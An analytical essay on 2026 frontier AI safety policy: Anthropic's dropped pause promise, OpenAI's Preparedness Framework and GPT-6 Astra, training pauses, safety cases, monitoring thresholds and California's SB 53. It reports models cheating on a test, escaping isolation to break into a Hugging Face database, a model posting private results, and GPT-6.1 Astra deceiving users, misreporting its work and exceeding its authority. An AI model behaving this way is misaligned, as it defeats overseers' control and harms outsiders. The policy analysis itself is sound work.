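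A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one company's pause would have to raise the risk from other companies to leave the world no safer. Suppose that four companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one company stops and nothing else changes, that chance falls to about 5.9%. To bring it back to 7.8%, the risk from each remaining company would have to rise from 2% to almost 2.7%. That could happen if the others relied on the first company's safety research or if a more reckless company took its customers, but it might not, and Anthropic gives no estimate of the effect.

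The same numbers show why marginal risk is an uncomfortable reason to proceed. Each of the four companies adds less than two percentage points to the total, so each can call its own contribution small, and all four proceed.

The argument is stronger for misuse than for AI systems that pursue their own goals. If a terrorist can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, a second model with the same ability may add very little danger. But each system that pursues its own goals can cause a disaster separately. Anthropic's promise to proceed only with safeguards covered both kinds of danger, and so does its reason for dropping the promise.

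The old footnote already allowed Anthropic to respond if a rival crossed a threshold recklessly or was about to, so the fear of being left behind doesn't fully explain why it needed a new policy. Under the new policy, Anthropic usually no longer has to point to a reckless rival before it goes ahead without the safeguards. Its best reason for wanting this is that a company may be unable to provide some of those safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a finding by RAND, a US research institute, that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that promised such security might have to pause indefinitely even if no competitor had yet acted recklessly.

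Anthropic adds that governments have been slower to act than it hoped, and that it could have kept its promise on paper by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet. It rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point in its favour, since an easy definition of ASL-4 would have attracted much less criticism than openly removing the promise.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

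The other reason is that if declaring a threshold crossed means a pause or very expensive safeguards, a company has a motive to find that its model has not crossed it. The people who decide may require stronger evidence that the model has crossed the threshold than that it has not, without noticing that they are doing so. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* made a similar complaint about the 2024 version, saying that employees designed tests as they went and sent the results to a chief executive with strong reasons to release.

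The record only partly supports this theory. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without proof that the model needed it, when the safeguards were ready and not too burdensome. With Opus 4.6, when tests no longer ruled out that the model had crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. Both are what one would expect if companies make a finding less readily when it would impose a greater burden on them, but neither proves that this happened.

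Anthropic should be more willing to admit that a model is dangerous now that doing so has milder consequences for the company. But if little happens after the admission, the public is better informed about the danger but less protected from it. Anthropic also still has some reason to avoid the admission, since a highly capable model can still trigger delays and an external review. A finding that AI systems pose a high risk across the industry may also oblige Anthropic to seek approval from the board and the Trust.

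Another solution would be to keep the consequences but let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. That person would need enough access to judge and no stake in the release. Anthropic recommends such independent judges for the industry, but it has not given one the power to decide about its own models. It says there are no well-established organisations for reviewing Risk Reports. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

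### Karnofsky's defence and the people who relied on the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite. He was not at Anthropic when it made its original promises. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Karnofsky's defence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky argues that developers know too little to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic came to regret some of its own. He prefers ambitious goals that a company can adjust as it learns. He also says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour Anthropic pausing alone.

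He is right that a rule written years ahead may turn out to be wrong. But people usually bind themselves in advance because they expect to be under pressure later, and a company with a finished model and impatient customers is under a lot of pressure. Publishing Karnofsky's list would help, because Anthropic could still decide whether to pause, and outsiders could ask why it hadn't if one of the listed circumstances arose.

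Many people had understood the old policy as a firm promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once rebuked a critic who had called the policy vague, writing that "the conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear". After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clear lines, and had not claimed that they would never move.

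The text partly supports Hubinger, because every version allowed amendments and the later ones contained the competitor clause. But someone who reads that a company "will" pause under clear conditions won't normally assume that it may change its mind first. If employees repeated the stronger reading to people deciding whether to support or join the company, Anthropic benefited from it and should have corrected it. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression, and count the resulting loss of trust among the new policy's drawbacks.

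Habryka considers the old rules unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon them, but that it should still face consequences for breaking a promise. He would also like Anthropic to stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause, though not because of this policy. Mowshowitz takes much the same view of the change. He thanks Anthropic for announcing it before it had to break the promise, which he thinks is much better than quietly editing the policy just before a release. But he concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent", so outsiders can only decide how far they trust Anthropic's leaders. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly harms its own interests.

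Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how governments and other developers would behave. He thinks the new commitments still matter to some extent because they give outsiders more to verify. Some commitments do remain, contrary to Mowshowitz's claim. Anthropic has promised to keep its current protections, publish Risk Reports and seek the Trust's approval in certain cases, and outsiders would notice if it failed to publish. But these promises mostly concern present safeguards and procedures, and the duty to hold back a more dangerous future model is now much weaker.

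### Whether honesty makes up for the lost promise

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. As they describe it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which it thought would leave it unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause when the time came, but it would then be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They prefer the third option because they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it will not follow.

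They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought it had given up less than many critics believed. They still expect the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. A company that publishes a report admitting a high risk and explaining why it is going ahead will probably attract much less public anger, and perhaps less attention from regulators, than one that breaks a famous promise. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own promises without adding comparable reports.

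Their verdict depends on comparing an honest account of Anthropic's plans with a promise it would have broken. The honest account is clearly the better of those two, but Anthropic could also have been honest about the limits of its old promise and still made stronger new ones. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap's safety goals, or required board approval for any release above a certain capability level. Neither depends on what competitors do or on security that nobody can yet build, and a board vote would take a few days.

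## OpenAI in 2026: from release conditions to safety cases for training

OpenAI still had a written promise to pause when Anthropic dropped its own. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, says the company will halt development of any model that reaches the framework's highest level of danger until it has specified safeguards to match. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later.

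### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and accelerating AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for instance, a High model might automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human guidance, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

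Under the main condition for a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it offers the model to customers. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High cyber model also needs strong security during development, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before employees use it on a large scale. For a Critical model, safeguards must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

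OpenAI could satisfy the halting rule by writing a document, because development has to stop only until the company has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. The separate duty to reduce the risk during development is more demanding, but OpenAI did not say what it requires. An appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models and ways to test them, but none for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

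### Who decides

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, weighs the scores along with other evidence. It may ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. If it finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it assesses the safeguards and recommends what to do.

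The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and only the board can overrule them. So the person who answers for the company's revenue and launch dates also accepts the remaining risk on its behalf.

For each safeguard, OpenAI promises to choose a measure of how well it works and a level it has to reach, much as the imaginary company Alder did with its forty laboratory questions. This could make the reviews effective, but OpenAI does not promise to publish those levels, and it may summarise or redact what it publishes about its safeguards.

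### Harm before any release decision

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model, using versions without the usual guardrails. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models cheated on the test, escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test.

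The harm occurred before anyone had to decide about a release, so the main condition for a High model never applied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who were not even passengers.

OpenAI had already warned in its framework that a model able to get around its isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to control every other risk. It had also listed trying to escape a container as evidence that a model does not reliably follow instructions. But it tied the safeguards against a misbehaving model to large-scale use inside the company, and it is unclear whether a test counts as such use.

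OpenAI's testing method widened the gap. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. This is sensible, because a model that refuses will look less capable than it is. But it means the model has the fewest safeguards during the test that determines which safeguards it needs.

The framework allows OpenAI to apply its rules at a chosen point in development if the company itself forecasts a severe risk before release. Breaking into one company's database is also far less serious than killing thousands of people, so OpenAI could have followed every rule about severe harm and still had this incident.

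The day before OpenAI reported the attack, it had disclosed that it had pulled back another unreleased model over safety concerns. OpenAI had told that model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model posted them publicly on GitHub. Transformer also warns that models which write much of a company's research code could slowly sabotage the development of their successors without doing anything dramatic.

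OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has a similar gap. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

### Astra becomes Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called this a preliminary assessment and had not classified the model. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber abilities before release.

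OpenAI said it was following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, it acted before it had a firm finding.

By 1 September, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* that, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it now believed Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* reports that OpenAI planned to restrict access at first and acknowledged that the stronger safeguards would sometimes interfere with legitimate work. The release began on 3 September with restrictions on the model's cyber functions.

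### Which condition did Astra meet?

Astra was possibly Critical for 25 days and officially Critical for two before its release began. If it was already Critical in early August, then under a strict reading of the halting rule, all work on it should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only part of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in mid-August some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

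OpenAI has two reasonable answers to this. It had not yet classified Astra as Critical, and the new security requirements could count as the standard it had to specify. Under the first answer, much depends on who decides when a finding is final. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI could therefore meet that requirement for Astra by tightening security in August, without having to decide on a complete halt.

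By the time of the designation, OpenAI could say that it had specified the safeguards, because the September announcement has a section on what Critical abilities require. It had expected to do this by updating the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI told reporters in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely drawn up in 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, as saying that requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see". This is sensible engineering, but it means OpenAI was setting the requirements for its first Critical model while preparing to launch it.

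OpenAI's finding that its safeguards were good enough needs a closer check than its designation of the model as Critical. OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating the danger, since a Critical designation brings extra duties under its own rules, although it also advertises the model's power. The safeguards finding allowed the launch, and the framework assigns that decision to the chief executive. *Safety Systems*, OpenAI's list of publications, describes its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra as covering "the remaining challenges of monitoring model reasoning". OpenAI therefore judged the protections sufficient while one of them still had known weaknesses. That can be the right decision if other layers compensate, but it is a judgement about how much weakness to tolerate.

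The condition was more than a formality, since it interrupted OpenAI's work on the model and restricted what most customers could use it for. It is much less clear that any result in the last days of August would have stopped the launch. OpenAI announced the designation only when it was nearly ready to release the model, so the public never saw it hold back a model it had declared Critical.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays unreleased

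OpenAI did hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October 2026. At the end of September, the company told the Wall Street Journal that it was scrapping the release over safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, or how well a model sticks to what people want from it.

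It had become more deceptive and more likely to exceed its authority. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

In this case, the refusal can be traced to a specific finding that the model had regressed from its predecessor, and the testers could get the company to act on it. The High and Critical thresholds would not have caught the problem, because they measure a model's capabilities and the fault was in its behavior. The framework does allow for evidence about behavior, since it requires a company that relies on a model's good values as a safeguard to show that it has found very little deception or scheming.

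Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the decision to the "normal course" of business. According to Mowshowitz's account of his CNBC remarks, Altman said OpenAI was not shipping the model because it would not have been good for users. If so, the company might have held it back without any safety policy, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. Commercial and safety reasons both favored withholding the model, so the case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was popular with customers but dangerous to other people.

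The decision still hurt OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought it left Anthropic in a strong position, with a newer and clearly better model. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI was skipping an update and still had a flagship to sell. It also hoped to train later models from the same base model, which would keep much of the money it had spent from being wasted.

Comparing a new model with the previous one is a practical test because OpenAI can do it without first deciding how much deception is acceptable. But if GPT-6 Astra was already too willing to deceive, a successor that was equally willing would still pass.

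### Stopping the training itself

OpenAI also interrupted training several times. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its frontier models on research computers for any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let individual tasks resume after checking them. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and expand its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August.

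Altman presented the August pause as keeping a commitment to intervene when abilities begin to outpace safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The framework did play a part, because OpenAI cited the preliminary finding about Astra. The only other recent development it cited was the break-in at Hugging Face.

The next pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced stronger network isolation, a research model in training got around the isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

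The monitoring worked better than the isolation. Business Today reports that OpenAI's system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran its records of the July attack through the new monitoring, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point where the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though catching a known incident in a test is easier than catching a new one.

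OpenAI set an unusually clear rule for these alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a warning about a critical security boundary is false. They should therefore pause when they are unsure, without first having to prove that the model is dangerous. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools after 7 August. It later built a control system that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

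These precautions required more computing power and slowed OpenAI's other work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. Monitoring therefore uses one-sixth of the combined total, somewhat less than the fifth of an entire computing cluster that eWeek described. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also acknowledged significant delays to its research. All these figures come from the company, but precautions that existed only on paper would be unlikely to lead to paused projects and a missing product.

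The August and September pauses are better evidence that OpenAI was willing to stop than that its written promises made it stop. Both came after models had already escaped. A condition that worked as intended would have delayed the July test until the environment was safe enough for it.

### Safety cases for training

At the end of September OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases about training. This partly provides the earlier start that Feakins and colleagues wanted. The guidelines have three parts and cover only reinforcement learning, leaving out internal use and public release (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

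The first part is about keeping the model from learning bad behaviour. Models in training sometimes earn a reward in an unintended way, such as by tampering with a test so that it passes. OpenAI recommends using AI agents and human checks to clean the training tasks so that such tricks earn no reward, and penalising models that try them. It also recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set limits that would block further progress if exceeded.

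Another recommendation is that the automated graders that assign rewards should not have access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If they did, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well and hides its intentions, and people would lose one of their best ways of noticing problems.

The other two parts cover containment and monitoring. Developers should repeatedly attack their own isolated environments with versions of the models they are training, fix the weaknesses they find, and do the same for any service the model could reach. They should store records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter. A live monitoring system should alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.

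These are good practices, and several would meet the test of being able to stop something. To turn them into a safety case, the developer would still have to state how safe the training run needs to be and explain why these measures are enough for that particular model.

The September escape shows why the explanation matters. At the start of that month, OpenAI could have written a safety case claiming that no model in training could harm outsiders because none could reach the internet. That claim would have failed within three weeks, even though engineers had just strengthened the isolation. A case that allowed for isolation failing and also relied on monitoring would have held up better, provided it showed that staff could intervene before an escaped model did damage.

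OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". It concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve. In September it said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that a company that fully carried them out would be far ahead of the field today.

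### Reviews at three stages

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases as a process OpenAI had already introduced. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. This closes part of the gap that the July attack exposed, since a model now has to pass a review before employees use it for practical work.

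OpenAI relies on different protections as a model gains more access. During research it does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation. If employees later connect a model to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, alignment and controls in the surrounding software become more important. At each stage, reviewers assess whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

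That is the right question, but it leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI also says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every deployment that the framework covers. The softer wording allows some reviews to stay with the staff who want the model to advance. It may reflect the larger number of decisions, since a company that trains many models cannot send every experiment to a committee of senior leaders.

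OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the company as testing models under the existing framework. The autumn publications on OpenAI's *Safety Systems* list include the initial guidelines for safety cases, but no new framework or complete safety case.

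A complete safety case may exist inside the company, and OpenAI would have good reasons to keep parts of it secret, including details of its defences. But so far outsiders have seen only descriptions of the method, so they cannot tell whether a particular training run went ahead because the argument was convincing or because the reviewers had received all the documents they expected.

### A shared threshold with no pass mark

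On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that the whole industry adopt such conditions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could relax as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

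OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

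InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges the numbers are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that developers split text into tokens differently. If two models give an entire passage the same probability, 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 2⁴, or 16, and 2², or 4. The second model looks far better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character on an agreed text, but they would also have to make sure no model had trained on it.

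Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This limitation is serious because OpenAI wrote its safety-case guidelines for reinforcement learning, which often improves step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at cyberattacks while its perplexity stayed the same. The other evaluations would have to detect the change, and OpenAI has not said how much weight it would give them.

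OpenAI published its own perplexity results over time to help establish a common measure, although they are commercially sensitive. InfoCom notes that the results come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

The case for shared rules is nevertheless strong. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Under its framework, it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly admit that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain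 stronger than the rival's. A company that does not know what its rivals are doing can hardly confirm that one of them has released such a model without comparable protection. Common standards with outside checks would supply that information and reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes that developers show they can monitor their models reliably. It chose this condition because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Brockman has warned that reading a model's chain of thought may work less well as models do more of their computation outside it. Developers would therefore face the most pressure to lower the pass mark just as they approached the threshold, which is a good reason to set the pass mark early.

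Setting it will be difficult because a detection rate means little by itself. A model that attempts something dangerous in one of every 100,000 tasks will make about 100 attempts over ten million tasks. A monitor that catches 99% of those attempts misses one. If the next model is harder to read and the monitor catches only 90%, it misses ten. The acceptable rate depends on how often the model tries, how many tasks it performs and how much harm a single missed attempt could do. OpenAI's proposal gives no figure for any of these. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

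## California: when the law holds a company to its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but mostly lets them decide what the framework says. A company can now be fined for breaking a promise it once made voluntarily, so it has a new reason to be careful about what it promises.

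In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and asked a group of experts for recommendations. SB 53 puts those recommendations into effect. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

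The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from its internal use of models. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. But the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and does not specify which safeguards are enough. A framework that left every decision to the chief executive's judgement would probably comply, as long as it described how the chief executive made those decisions.

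When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

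SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks or how they manage them, and large developers may not misstate whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

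Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, because most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if it causes no harm, provided it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

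It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under this rule. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The models were being tested at the time, but for their hacking skills and not for whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the company and the state could reasonably disagree about whether the exception applied.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general, or certain colleagues, that their company has broken the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These measures may do more than the publishing rules to expose commitments that a company meets only on paper, because outsiders can compare a framework with a system card but usually can't tell whether anyone read the evidence before signing.

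### The penalties

A large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that spots a breach can do no more than publicise it and hope the state acts.

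A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, and far less for the leading developers. Delaying a major release by a few weeks would probably cost them more. The publicity from losing such a case might worry them more than the fine. SB 53 itself does not provide for orders to stop a release or withdraw a model.

A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. If the law had been in force in May 2025, it would have allowed Anthropic to narrow its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4, because Anthropic published and explained the change. The law's text even seems to let a company weaken a condition, release a model the next day and publish the new wording three weeks later. But if the company claimed in the meantime to be following the framework still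 on its website, it would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements.

### The incentive to write vaguely

The more precisely a company writes its promise, the easier it is for the state to prove a breach. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released a programming model that exceeded the company's published limit on dishonesty. If xAI exceeded such a limit today with a model large enough for the law to cover, the state could make most of its case by comparing the score with the limit. xAI's current rule relies instead on an overall judgement that the risks are acceptable, so the state would have to show that xAI never made that judgement or did not honestly believe it.

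A lawyer reviewing a draft framework therefore has good reason to replace "fewer than 5%" with "acceptably low", and "will" with "may". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, has a lot of such wording. OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and takes advice from outside experts "as available and appropriate". Some of that flexibility may be sensible, since nobody knows which tests will still be useful in a year, but it also makes the promises very hard to break.

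Several parts of the law weaken the incentive to write vague commitments. A company can be fined for failing to publish "a compliant document", so a framework that did not describe its thresholds at all would be a violation. The ban on misleading statements also covers vague ones. Because the fines are small, a company whose reputation for firm commitments attracts customers or staff may decide to keep those commitments.

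There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. In the law's first six months, xAI dropped its numerical limits and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But xAI had kept the limits when it first revised its framework to comply, and Anthropic gave other reasons for its change. Both changes would fit an effort to reduce legal risk, but both could easily have happened without the law.

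California could reduce the incentive by requiring each framework to state, for every threshold, what finding would count as crossing it and what the company would then do. Companies would still choose which findings count, and some would choose ones that never occur, but outsiders could see what they had chosen.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company can also limit its legal exposure by keeping its more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, and designated it as the framework the law requires. OpenAI also uses the document as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The document's stated aim is to meet "baseline legal requirements".

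OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. In the post announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

A company can reasonably keep two documents. California's law starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, while OpenAI's own policy starts at thousands, and the law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A company may also be more willing to try demanding rules if a mistake in them does not break the law, and companies would probably make fewer voluntary promises if every one became legally binding.

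However, OpenAI's strictest promise, the halting rule for Critical models, appears only in the voluntary document. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but OpenAI does not say what happens to development if the risk is too high. OpenAI also decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

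This separation might not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Preparedness Framework fairly well. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how it governs deployment. The state could argue that both are binding. OpenAI could reply that the law refers to one published framework and that the company has named which one that is. Either way, OpenAI is barred from making misleading claims about following the Preparedness Framework, because the ban covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

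### The dispute over missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerns the risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but did not publish a tier for any of them in any category.

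OpenAI did publish results under the Preparedness Framework. For cyberattacks, readers learn nearly as much from these as they would from a tier, because the definition of Tier 3 is very close to that of Critical, the level OpenAI assigned to Astra. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control.

Which tier a model belongs in for that risk became an urgent question after July. A Tier 2 model can do an expert's work on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its chain of thought. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and its developer can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so readers had good reason to want to know which tier OpenAI placed it in.

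The text of the framework gives the Midas Project considerable support. OpenAI writes that when it decides whether to accept a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It says it documents its results in a model report, which it equates with the report SB 53 requires. The law requires that report to summarise the company's assessments and their results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for these models, it should have published a summary, and if it did not assess it, it seems to have departed from its framework.

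But the same text gives OpenAI some room to disagree. OpenAI uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the accusation is weak for that category. It also never explicitly promises to publish a tier number.

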